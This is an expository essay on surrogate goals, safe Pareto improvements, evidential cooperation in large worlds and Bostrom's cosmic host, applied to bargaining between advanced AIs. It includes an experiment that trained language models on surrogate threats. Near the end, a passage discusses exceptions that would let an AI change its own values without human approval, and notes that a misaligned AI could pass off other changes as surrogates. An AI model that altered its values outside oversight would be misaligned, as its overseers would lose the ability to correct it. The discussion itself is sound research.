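Two AIs that can read each other's code may still fail to agree, and one may then carry out a threat it has committed to. An AI can prepare for this before contact by giving itself a surrogate goal, typically a strong dislike of something harmless, in the hope that anyone who wants to threaten it will target that goal instead of its original goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently suggested something similar.

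The term "surrogate goal" comes from Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). In his example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice therefore makes herself care as much about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across as she does about staying alive. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and Alice may well pay. But if she refuses and Bob makes it, she is still alive.

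Such a sphere would weigh just under 900 kilograms, a trivial amount of material for a superintelligence. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses a surrogate goal that works at any scale, which is to prevent the threatener from burning its own money.

Suppose an older AI demands 10 of a younger AI's 100 star systems, and has bound itself to destroy 50 of them if the younger one refuses. Destroying them would use up resources the older AI values as much as 2 star systems. The younger AI gives in 80% of the time. On average, the older AI gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, and the younger one loses 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18.

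Now suppose the younger AI had earlier made itself hate it when others burn their own resources to pressure it. It treats a threat to burn 2 star systems' worth of fuel exactly like a threat to destroy 50 of its own star systems. The older AI can make either threat. The table measures the younger AI's losses by its original values.

| | Threat to destroy star systems | Threat to burn fuel |
|---|---|---|
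| Older AI's average gain | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Younger AI's average loss from giving in | 8 | 8 |
| Younger AI's average loss from threats carried out | 10 | 0 |

The older AI gains exactly as much as before, so it has no reason to object or to switch. The younger AI can give it a reason to switch by reacting slightly more strongly to the burning of fuel. If burning 1.9 star systems' worth of fuel is enough, the older AI's average gain rises to 7.62.

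The younger AI still loses 8 by giving in, since a surrogate goal doesn't prevent extortion. A surrogate goal also works only against threats, meaning harm the other side would do only because the victim dislikes it. An older AI that wants the younger one's star systems for itself will take them no matter what the younger one has chosen to dislike.

### What makes a good surrogate

The surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with the AI's other activities. Platinum spheres of one exact size don't occur naturally, so Alice can ignore them until someone threatens her. Baumann prefers a dislike that becomes active only in response to a threat, but then the AI has to distinguish threats from offers of trade, which is hard. The surrogate should also be separate from the original goals. If Alice chose preventing murder as her surrogate, Bob could threaten both goals with one death threat. Finally, there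 should be no upper limit on how much the surrogate can be harmed, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes makes a bigger sphere instead of adding a threat to her life.

The threatener must also lose about as much by carrying out the surrogate threat as by carrying out the original one. Suppose the younger AI gives in only 10% of the time. Threatening its star systems then gains the older AI 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 on average, so the threat isn't worth making. But if the younger AI reacts the same way to a small platinum sphere that takes almost no resources to make, threatening to make one gains the older AI about 1 on average, so the surrogate creates a reason to make a threat that nobody would otherwise have made.

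A surrogate goal is also a problem if carrying out threats against it would set the threatener back too much, because the threatener will then threaten the original goal instead. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists the threatener's private information as one of the two main obstacles. His later model, in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), covers drawbacks known only to the threatener, such as damage to its reputation or the reactions of third parties. An AI that has never met its rival knows even less about such drawbacks. The loss from burning resources is easier to estimate, because an AI of any origin gives up roughly what it burns.

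Yudkowsky doubted that an AI would keep its surrogate goal. Once it really hates platinum spheres, it has the same reason to protect itself from threats to make them, so it may adopt a second surrogate or delete the first. Baumann answers that the AI could also make itself care about keeping its new goals, though he isn't sure how best to do this. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it will take threats against the surrogate seriously if that is the best policy by its original values.

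### The Demand Game

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties play a game that leaves each of them at least as well off as under their original play, whatever that would have been. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want the oil under the desert between them. Each can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Aliceland's payoff comes first.

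| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army always does better than one without, so both raise armies. That leaves the four cells at the top left, which form a game of Chicken. If both demand the desert, they fight a war and each gets −3.

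The two parliaments leave the decision to expert representatives, Alice and Bob, and don't know what the representatives will do. But the parliaments can change the instructions, so they tell Alice and Bob not to raise armies and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as though it were worth −3 to each side. Alice and Bob now face the following game.

| | Bob demands | Bob refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Alice demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
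| Alice refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the same numbers as in the armed game, so Alice and Bob should play it the same way. Whenever they would have fought a war, they now both send a leader to claim the desert, and each country really gets 1. In every other case, the countries get what they would have got before.

Oesterheld and Conitzer need to assume only that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Nobody has to estimate how likely war was, but an estimate shows the size of the gain. In the armed game's only symmetric equilibrium, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. Each country gets 0.75 on average in that game, and 1 on average with the new instructions.

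Both countries have to take part. A country that disarmed alone would get −5, so each parliament makes its instructions public, binding, and conditional on the other parliament giving the same ones.

In some games, one side can make the change alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource and disagree about which of two projects to work on. The first robot gains by stealing the resource, so the second guards the resource closely, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal and have it value each combination of projects as it would if it were stealing and the second robot were guarding. The second robot can then stop guarding, and the two settle their disagreement about projects as they would have before.

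### Keeping demands where they were

Once the countries have disarmed, Aliceland would like Alice to always demand the desert. If Bob demands it a quarter of the time, Aliceland then gets 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75 on average instead of 1. Only a binding instruction to treat a clash as a war keeps Alice from always demanding the desert, and Bobbesia has reason to disarm only if it can trust that the instruction is binding.

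A critic argued in 2021 that this trust is often unrealistic, using the example of bandits who rob caravans. A caravan's owner promises that his guards will resist toy guns exactly as often as real ones, and that a guard hit by a toy gun will play dead until the robbery is over. The bandits may as well use toys. But the owner now has reason to hire guards who always resist, since toy guns hurt nobody. If the bandits foresee this, they will bring real guns. If each side expects the other to adapt, the guards will resist bandits who have real guns, and people will die.

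Defenders replied that the caravan's owner must commit himself not to do this, just as someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem shouldn't switch to taking both once the million is in the box. Two people in a dispute could make a similar commitment by paying their lawyers according to the result of the safe version of the game. If a client then begged his lawyer never to give in, the lawyer would have a financial reason to ignore him. But the client could still get around this by hiring a more aggressive lawyer from the start.

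The critic's strongest case is a world in which many firms repeatedly send AIs to bargain for them. Firms with more aggressive AIs gradually win, and threateners can't tell whether an AI is more stubborn than it would have been if nobody had thought of surrogate goals. The critic accepted that this might matter less for a single dominant AI acting for a whole civilization, which is the kind of AI most likely to meet another one in space. If it changes its goals all at once, the new goals will guide everything it does afterward, including how many weapons it builds and how firmly it bargains.

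The same problem affects simulated war, in which two AIs that fail to agree accept the outcome of a simulation instead of fighting. Single combat between champions is a historical precedent. Suppose an older AI would win a war with probability 8/9 and the war would destroy a third of all resources. A real war gives the older AI 59% of the original total on average and the younger one 7%. A simulated war gives them 89% and 11% on average, so if talks fail, both do better with a simulated war than a real one.

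But under the Nash bargaining rule, as calculated earlier, the younger AI gets 24% from successful talks if a war would destroy a third of everything, and only 11% if it would destroy nothing. The younger AI should therefore agree to a simulated war only if the older AI will demand no more in the talks than it would if the alternative were a real war.

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, distinguishes two versions of such a condition. The weaker one requires an AI's demands to be the same as if the other side had refused to take part. The stronger one requires them to be the same as if the AI had known about the refusal before choosing its demands. An AI that demands 60% of a territory from everyone meets the weaker condition. If it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side would refuse, it fails the stronger one, because the hope of a harmless conflict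 led it to demand more. DiGiovanni doesn't know which condition is necessary.

### Renegotiating before a fight

Oesterheld and Conitzer's countries had no idea how likely their representatives were to fight. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers players who do assign probabilities, perhaps wrongly, to what the other side will do. Each player submits the program it expects to do best.

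In their example, two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. The first slot gives their owners payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives 1 and 3, and the third gives 1 and 1. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. The assistants can end up picking different slots if each is confident enough that the other will yield.

A renegotiating program adds a second stage:

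1. It checks whether the other program renegotiates too. If not, it follows its original plan.
2. It works out what would happen if both programs followed their original plans.
3. If the result would be wasteful, each program names a set of outcomes that it would accept instead. What it names can depend on the other program.
4. If the two sets overlap, both programs carry out an outcome from the overlap, which a fixed rule selects. Otherwise, they follow their original plans.

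DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player does no worse by using a program of this kind that will fall back at least as far as a certain minimum. This minimum is the lowest payoff the player would get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. When both players use such programs, each gets at least this minimum, which is 1 in the example. A failed negotiation would have left both players with 0 when a total of 4 was available, so the programs prevent at least half of the loss.

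The fallback is safe to offer because it gives the second player no new reason to hold out. The first player offers to accept outcomes in which the second gets 1, which the second could have had by giving in completely. If the first player offered more, the second might refuse the first slot to get the better offer.

How much this would help two AIs depends on what they are fighting over. Suppose each securely owns 40 star systems, they disagree about another 20, and a war would leave each with 10. An AI that gave up all the disputed systems would still have 40, so the guarantee is 40 each. War would destroy 80 of the 100 systems, and the guarantee would save 60 of those. If instead the whole territory is in dispute and a war would leave both with nothing, the guarantee is also nothing. It wouldn't help the two AIs that went to war over their different rules of fairness, but it would still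 protect them from threats to do something worse than take everything they had.

The players might do better than the guaranteed minimum if their sets happen to overlap at better outcomes. But DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that, in any game where interests partly conflict, some beliefs leave the players with no more than that minimum.

The proof assumes that the players can read each other's programs exactly, submit them at the same time, and prefer to renegotiate when it costs them nothing. It also assumes they are certain that no one will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. This last assumption is the most doubtful for AIs from different civilizations. As DiGiovanni points out in the agenda, a rival might bargain harder against every AI that renegotiates, without looking closely at its program. He adds that the 2024 program needs reworking because it makes its fallback offer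 unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. He thinks the fix is simple but hasn't yet confirmed this formally.

### Being believed in time

A threatener chooses its target based on what it believes about the AI's goals. If Bob thinks that Alice's hatred of platinum spheres is a ruse, he will threaten her life as before. She is no worse off than if she hadn't changed, because she still reacts to death threats in the old way. If she only pretends to hate the spheres and Bob believes her, he will threaten her with a sphere even though she doesn't care about it. But a rival that can inspect her mind would know that she was pretending.

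Once Alice has changed her goals, she has reason to keep quiet about it, because she now wants nobody to make the sphere. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change before making it. He also suggests that AIs could have surrogate goals from the start, and that a threatener might verify them by running a faithful simulation.

An AI that hasn't detected its neighbors cannot tell them about its surrogate goal. A neighbor that simulates the AI in detail will find the surrogate anyway. But if the neighbor is only guessing at what AIs are generally like, it will never come up with something as specific as a sphere of 42.82 cm. It might think of the burning of resources, a more obvious choice, but nobody has shown that AIs of separate origin would settle on it.

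An AI can also adopt a surrogate goal too late. If the older AI has already bound itself to destroy 50 star systems, the threatened AI can't change the target by starting to hate the burning of fuel. An AI that fixed its own demands knowing that it would later adopt a surrogate may also have had no real stake in the threats those demands would provoke. An AI that adopts the surrogate first will hate what happens if it demands too much. DiGiovanni therefore thinks that surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

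This order also suits an AI that plans to resist threats. If the younger AI in the first example gave in to just under one threat in six, the older one would lose slightly by threatening it. But others might punish the younger AI for adopting this policy, and Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first so that the punishment also targets that goal.

### Language models with a surrogate goal

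Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can treat a surrogate threat as it would a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person or business that the model acts for. In a typical scenario, a competitor threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless the business leaves a local market. In the surrogate version, the competitor threatens to burn the $100 instead. The model should give in to both threats equally often.

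They tried four methods:

- They explained surrogate goals to the model in its instructions.
- They trained the model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
- They divided the task into three steps. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrote it as an ordinary threat. It then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original.
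- They used the same three steps, but first trained the model to do the rewriting.

Training the model to respond alike and the three-step method worked about equally well, and both worked far better than instructions alone. Oesterheld and colleagues also checked for side effects by giving the models pointless threats, situations in which someone might burn money without threatening anyone, and standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. The three-step method did best on these checks, because a model that finds no surrogate threat responds as usual. The instructions and the training had strong unwanted effects on some models and tests.

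The three-step method hides the surrogate threat from the model while the model decides whether to give in. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model might be less likely to give in if it knew that no real harm would follow, and the bandits had the same worry about the caravan. A superintelligence would find it harder to hide the surrogate threat from itself. The experiment also had no threatener who could choose between the two threats, so it didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate and switch to it. Oesterheld and colleagues did all of the training on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models.

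### How an AI could lose the option

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda assumes that advanced AIs will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without help. Its main concern is that people or early AIs will rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution. If a war between AIs then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot ask anyone. The exception would need careful wording, since a misaligned AI could try to pass off some other change as a surrogate goal.

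The center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, or misunderstand the idea when someone explains it to them. It also plans to study when an AI would want to take part, write advice for AI companies on keeping the option open, and prepare to hand some of this research to AIs. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of background material, though he calls this evidence anecdotal.

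### Acting alone and acting first

An AI can adopt a surrogate goal by itself, as the younger AI in the first example could, and it gains as soon as one threatener believes in the goal and switches to threatening that goal instead. If every threatener ignores the surrogate, the AI loses very little, provided that it still responds to ordinary threats as it did before. Some versions make the AI give in less often to ordinary threats, so that threateners have a stronger reason to switch. These versions carry more risk, because a threatener that doesn't understand the surrogate will be refused more often and do more damage. The Demand Game and renegotiation, by contrast, protect an AI only if the other side takes part.

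Two AIs can both adopt surrogate goals without interfering with each other, so neither has to act first, unlike the drivers in Chicken. DiGiovanni leaves open whether moving first would make the other side more or less willing to join a safe Pareto improvement that requires both. But an AI's deadline for adopting a surrogate goal depends mainly on its own plans, because it should adopt the goal before deciding what to demand from others and which threats to resist.

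## Cooperation with AIs that will never be met

Surrogate goals and readable code only help an AI with rivals it might one day meet. Most AIs may be permanently out of reach, because the universe is probably much larger than the region any civilization could travel to. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argued that an agent can still gain from civilizations it will never contact. On this view, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the agent should help advance their values, because its decision to do so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are advancing its own.

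### From a letter game to the universe

Oesterheld starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't communicate. Each replies "C" or "D". A "C" gives every other player $2, and a "D" gives the sender $5. Hofstadter tells the players that he picked them because they reason alike about such puzzles. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by replying "D". But if everyone replies "D", each gets only $5, whereas if everyone replies "C", each gets 19 × $2 = $38.

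If the other 19 are exact copies, the case for replying "C" is the same as the case for cooperating with a psychological twin. A weaker resemblance may be enough. If replying "C" raises each other participant's chance of doing the same by r, it brings in an extra $38 × r on average and costs $5, so it pays when r is above about 13%.

Distant civilizations are in a similar position if they care what happens in places they will never see. Oesterheld imagines an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It could remove a bit more, which is worth 1 to it, or build a flourishing society, which is worth 100 to agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent that cares about art lives in a world full of interesting things and suffering. It could relieve that suffering with little loss to its own goals. If the two agents reason alike, each can treat its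 own decision to help as evidence that the other helps too.

Such cooperation can't work for every AI. An AI that wants paperclips anywhere might gain from the help of distant AIs, but one that wants them only in its own galaxy would gain nothing.

### How much resemblance is enough

Suppose an AI can give up 1 unit of what it values to create 3 units of what a distant AI values, and the distant AI has the same choice. Let r be the chance that the distant AI helps if this one does, minus the chance that it helps if this one doesn't. Helping then brings in 3r units on average and costs 1, so it pays when

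3r > 1,

which means when r is above one-third.

If each AI is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, r is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and helping brings in 1.8 units. If the likelihood is only 60%, r is 0.2 and helping brings in 0.6 units, less than the one unit the AI gives up. An AI that expects its partner to help 95% of the time, whatever it does itself, has an r of zero, and by this reasoning it should keep its unit.

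Oesterheld expects correlations between strangers to be weak, but thinks the number of agents makes up for this. If one AI's cooperation makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect ten million more cooperators. Whether this is enough depends on whom they help. If all the agents want different things and each helps one other at random, an AI gets help from only one of them on average, even if everyone cooperates, and the threshold is still 3r > 1. Having more agents lowers the threshold only if many of them share the same values, or if one act can serve many different values at once, as choosing "C" does in Hofstadter's game.

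Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, works out the case in which many agents share each set of values. What an AI does with its own resources then hardly matters to it, compared with what all the others do. Suppose a million distant AIs share its values and a million others have different ones. If it helps, each of those with different values is more likely by r to create 3 units for it. But each of those that share its values is more likely, by some other fraction s, to give up a unit that it would have valued. Helping pays if

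3r × 1,000,000 > s × 1,000,000 + 1,

or in practice if 3r > s. If r and s are both 1%, the AI gains 30,000 units and loses 10,001. If s is 5%, it loses 50,001. A tiny correlation can therefore be enough, but only if the AI's correlation with agents that share its values isn't more than three times as strong as its correlation with the rest.

### Would minds of different origin correlate?

An AI's decisions might correlate only with those of its near copies, which would mostly share its values, so it would gain little by trading with them. Oesterheld replies that a decision theory can be combined with almost any goals. Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, for example, agree that non-causal considerations matter but have very different values. However, both are human, so their example is weak evidence about AIs from different planets.

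Some correlations might be negative, so that helping would make certain agents less likely to help. Oesterheld points out that the correlations within a group can only be so negative on average, and that this limit gets tighter as the group grows. For example, if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C do the same thing. Positive correlations have no such limit, since everyone in a group can make the same choice.

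The more serious worry is that s may be much larger than r. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably shouldn't guide advanced superintelligences either. The case for ECL depends on the ratio between these two correlations, and nobody has measured either. The Center on Long-Term Risk did some of the work on ECL, but its *Overview* of the subject says that ECL is not currently one of the center's research priorities.

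### Resemblance instead of simulation

In acausal trade, each AI models the other's conditional policy and helps only if it predicts that the other would help in return. FairBot works this way, cooperating only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Acausal trade requires a detailed model of the partner, whereas evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) requires only some reason to think that the partner reasons similarly. Treutlein thinks that humans might be able to take part in ECL but that acausal trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AIs.

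The forum discussion of *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (ECL), a list of objections and replies, suggests further differences between ECL and trade. A trader usually wants to verify that its partner is cooperating, but ECL doesn't require this. Learning a lot about a partner helps a trader but may be bad for ECL. Commitment races also don't seem to make much sense in ECL.

Pretending to help distant values doesn't work either, because no distant AI will see the pretence, and it is evidence that others are pretending too. Special exemptions fail for a similar reason. Oesterheld imagines a player named Dennis who decides that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but the same reasoning would lead a player named Dana to exempt Dana.

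Treutlein nevertheless sees no principled distinction between ECL and acausal trade. To judge how a similar but not identical mind will respond to its choice, an AI has to predict what that mind will conclude, while that mind is trying to predict what the AI will conclude. Their conclusions may depend on how each has committed itself to respond. If so, commitment races could return, and an AI that relied on resemblance alone would have misjudged its position. Max Daniel, who read a draft of Treutlein's report, connected this problem with his doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans.

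### Helping those who can't help back

ECL also gives an AI a reason to be kind to weaker civilizations that it does meet. In a variant of Hofstadter's game that Oesterheld calls the donation ladder, players in a long line can each either give the next player $5 or keep $2. Nobody can repay the player who helped them. But a player who doesn't know its place in the line probably has someone before it, facing the same choice. Giving pays if it raises the probability of that player's gift by more than 40 percentage points.

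Oesterheld applies this to an advanced civilization that finds a primitive one with very weak defenses. Its advisers recommend destroying the primitive civilization and taking its resources. But the advanced civilization doesn't know whether a stronger one will someday find it. If its decision correlates with those of stronger civilizations, then by sparing the weaker one it gains evidence that they will spare it too. 9-tsiak reached a similar policy through threats and a simulated negotiation, which Oesterheld's argument doesn't require.

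The argument fails if the players know their positions. The first player has nobody before it, so it keeps its $2. The second can foresee this and keeps its $2 too, as does the third, and so on. An AI that knew it was the strongest in the universe would be in the first player's position. Oesterheld suggests that civilizations might conceal themselves partly to keep everyone ignorant of the ranking. They could also solve the problem by committing to give before they learn their rank.

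### Unequal partners

AIs of unequal power can both gain from cooperating. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, in regions with no contact. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Spending on Bob's goals has diminishing returns within each region, so x units spent on them in one region are worth √(2x) to him. If each works alone, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Under the Nash bargaining rule, each spends 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob about 3.85. Alice gains because Bob spends 3.15 units on her goals, more than the 1.85 she spends on his.

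A party that can do little for anyone else is harder to include. Treutlein describes three players who each get 3 if they work alone. The first two can get 5 each by helping each other. If they include the third, the Nash rule gives them 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so they would rather leave it out. But Oesterheld warns that an agent that looks for rules to exclude others should expect others to look for rules that exclude it. He makes an exception for agents that don't cooperate on this basis at all.

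The gain also depends on how common the AI thinks other values are. Treutlein models two kinds of agent, each of which thinks its own kind is at least as common as the other. In his model, being unsure whether agents with other values reason similarly has the same effect as thinking there are fewer of them. His formulas give the following gains over working alone.

| Share of distant agents thought to have the other values | Gain if utility is the square root of resources | Gain if utility is logarithmic, with a billion units of resources |
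|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

An AI that gives other values only a tenth of the weight it gives its own has almost nothing to gain from cooperating if its utility is square-root, but the gain is still worthwhile if its utility is logarithmic.

Distant AIs also have to choose the same compromise without communicating. Treutlein proves that, under certain assumptions, they miss out on possible gains unless all of them maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. He thinks the Nash rule is a plausible way to find the weights, because it follows from a few simple principles that others might discover. If two AIs that never meet choose different fairness rules, they lose part of the gain but can't go to war over it.

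### What an AI loses by learning

Oesterheld sums up another story with the phrase "lack of knowledge is evidential power." A player is about to mail a "C" when a postal worker looks at the card. The postal workers have become almost perfect at predicting replies, and this one says that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. The player's own reply is no longer useful evidence about the others, so the player switches to "D". Every other player hears a similar forecast and does the same, which is why the forecasts are right. A forecast that everyone else would cooperate would have had the same effect, since a player who knew this would also gain $5 by defecting.

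The AI in the earlier example is 80% likely to match its distant partner, so r is 0.6. If it gets a forecast of the partner's choice that is right 99% of the time, whatever the AI itself does, r falls to about 0.04 and helping is no longer worthwhile. This holds whichever choice the forecast predicts. Any forecast that is right more than about 87% of the time pushes r below one-third.

In this respect, a young AI that knows little about others has more influence than an old one that has simulated thousands of them, but it may have less to offer. If all the AIs guess each other's values correctly only half the time, and a wrong guess helps nobody, each sacrifice creates 1.5 units on average instead of 3. Then r has to be above two-thirds.

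An AI can keep the advantages of both by deciding early whether to cooperate and learning later how to do it. Oesterheld shows why the order matters with an example of two agents who will share control of a cake machine. Agent 1 values strawberry cake at 2 and vanilla at 1, and agent 2 the reverse. Each can send itself a given amount of cake or send the other 20% more. Suppose the two flavors are equally likely, and the agents agree to send all the cake to whoever prefers the flavor before they know which one the machine makes. Each then expects 2.2, compared with 1.5 if each serves itself. If they later learn that the machine makes vanilla, agent 1 gets nothing and wishes it hadn't agreed. Only agents who will keep to the agreement after learning which of them it favors can get this gain.

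Updateless agents will do so. Oesterheld therefore recommends becoming updateless before learning anything that shows who gains from the compromise. Committing to cooperate is less dangerous than committing to a demand, but an AI that sets the weights while it knows very little could still set them badly. It may also have plenty of time to commit, because Oesterheld doubts that anyone will soon know enough about the whole universe to change the weights much, and no signal can arrive from the most distant civilizations.

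An AI that starts out with causal decision theory could lose the option of taking part in ECL by improving itself. As explained earlier, it has reason to change its decision rule only for dilemmas that have not yet begun. The new rule would let it cooperate with copies made from it later, but not with AIs that developed independently. If it then locked in the new rule, it would never take part in ECL. Oesterheld thinks that perhaps the most important practical step is to make sure future superintelligences reason correctly about decision theory.

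### If only causes count

The whole inference fails under causal decision theory, because an AI's choice has no causal effect on what the distant AIs do. An AI that gives up a unit for them gains nothing in return.

Critics add that acting on evidence alone can lead to absurd choices. In Yudkowsky's example, people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't, but only because a gene causes both the abscesses and the habit. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Giving up gum to get better news about one's genes would be foolish. Oesterheld answers that the gene correlates with the choice because it influences it, whereas two agents correlate in ECL because they reason similarly. Several decision theories recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with a twin.

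Treutlein mentions that an AI that is unsure which side is right might cooperate anyway. In the example with two million distant AIs and correlations of 1%, helping gains 19,999 units if evidential reasoning is correct and loses 1 if it isn't. If the AI simply weighs these amounts by probability, it should help as long as it gives evidential reasoning more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being correct. One reason to be suspicious of this result is that it comes from multiplying a small probability by a large number of agents, and the required probability shrinks towards zero as the universe gets larger. Treutlein's model also assumes a finite number of agents, although he thinks the universe is most likely to be large enough for ECL if it is infinite.

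### Guessing what strangers want

An AI can't ask distant agents what they value, so Oesterheld would start from the values that biological and cultural evolution tend to produce, and would favor outcomes that many value systems approve of. He also thinks agents should stop working on questions where opposing sides are about equally strong. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who proposed that charities for and against gun control take the parts of their budgets that would cancel out and give that money to a cause both support.

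Evolution is a better guide to the values of biological species than to those of the AIs they build. An AI whose makers lost control of it might want to compute digits of some number or make platinum spheres, and nobody could infer this from how its makers evolved. If such AIs control most of the universe's resources, a newcomer would not help them by promoting the values of evolved beings. It could still learn something about their values by studying how attempts to build an AI usually go wrong, and its own makers may have left it plenty of evidence about this.

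## Bostrom's proposal to build an AI that older civilizations would accept

An AI that takes part in ECL has to guess what distant strangers value. It might also ask whether they already have rules that a newcomer ought to follow. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that they may well have such rules, and that people should therefore build a superintelligence that these strangers would welcome. The paper is a draft in outline form, and many steps of its argument are only a sentence or two long.

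Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for those whose preferences and agreements dominate at the scale of everything that exists. The host might consist of superintelligences, civilizations that span galaxies, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods.

### Why a host probably exists

Bostrom doesn't rely on there being aliens nearby. He considers it far from certain that the observable universe contains any, and arguably not even likely. But he thinks a host could exist in several other ways:

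- Space may be infinite, in which case it probably contains infinitely many advanced civilizations.
- Some theories of cosmic inflation and string theory allow for a vast number of other universes.
- We may live in a simulation, and then at least one simulator exists.
- A powerful god would count as a host by definition.
- Humans may one day build a superintelligence that becomes part of the host.

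The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch, could make it more likely that we are simulated. Suppose a quantum coin toss decides whether a simulator arises, and a simulator would run a thousand copies of our history. If only one outcome happens, and we reject the self-indication assumption, the chance that we are in a simulation is about 50%. If both happen, in branches of equal weight, simulated histories outweigh real ones by 500 to 1, so the chance is about 99.8%.

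This is the best-supported part of the argument, but it has little bearing on contact. Bostrom's reasons from physics mostly concern beings in other universes or too far away ever to reach us. He is least sure that the host includes older civilizations that could meet our AI at a border.

### Influence where the host has no control

Parts of the universe may be out of the host's reach because intelligent life is so sparse. Simulators could reach every part of their simulation but might choose not to interfere. Bostrom compares them to parents who could legally inject their child with a serum that would make the child want to take over the family farm. The parents might decide against it out of respect for the child's autonomy and still hope the child chooses the farm.

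The host could influence such places through what it does elsewhere. For example, an isolated AI might want as much art as possible to exist, anywhere. A distant civilization might make art in its own galaxies only if it predicts that the isolated AI treats weaker beings well. If the AI accepts acausal influence, it has a reason to treat weaker beings well.

An AI can also come within the host's reach later, for example by meeting an older civilization. If that civilization will be able to find out how the AI behaved before they met, even an AI that follows causal decision theory has a reason to behave well beforehand.

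Members of the host may also care about a newcomer's behavior for indirect reasons. If one member wants something from a second, and the second bases its decisions on how it expects newcomers to act, the first has a reason to care how newcomers act. Bostrom thinks such links could help members with very different goals coordinate.

### How preferences could become norms

The host might be anything from a single mind to many minds hostile to one another. Bostrom suggests two ways its members could come to share norms.

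They might develop similar values. Perhaps wise beings tend to agree, or perhaps societies that can redesign themselves with the help of AI advisers settle into similar arrangements. Nearly all AIs that escape their makers' control might even end up with the same wrong goal.

Alternatively, members with different values might coordinate, either through contact or by modeling each other's choices. Bostrom points out that even enemies can favor the same norm. Two countries at war might both wish that someone powerful enough would force them to stop.

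A critic who examined the proposal on LessWrong in 2026 distinguishes norms from domination. A norm lasts because many parties expect each other to follow it and can respond if someone doesn't. If one party can impose a rule on the others while giving up almost nothing, it dominates them. If attack is easy between galaxies, the oldest civilization may be able to dictate the rules. If defense is strong, even a small civilization can refuse, so the rules have to be acceptable to it too. A newcomer may have to obey in either case, but it has less moral reason to obey a civilization that dominates it.

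The critic also doubts that norms could cover much. Two civilizations that meet can check what happens near their border, but not deep inside each other's territory. Negotiations over such distances may take so long that each side effectively gets one move.

Many advanced civilizations may not want to influence anyone. They might hide out of fear, blend into their surroundings, or lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing. If most are like this, the host represents only a minority, and the critic thinks the host's preferences then have a weaker moral claim on everyone else.

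### Why obey?

The prudential reason to follow the host's norms is that our prospects may depend on it. Bostrom also gives three possible moral reasons.

1. Morality might partly consist of such norms, or of an idealized version of them.
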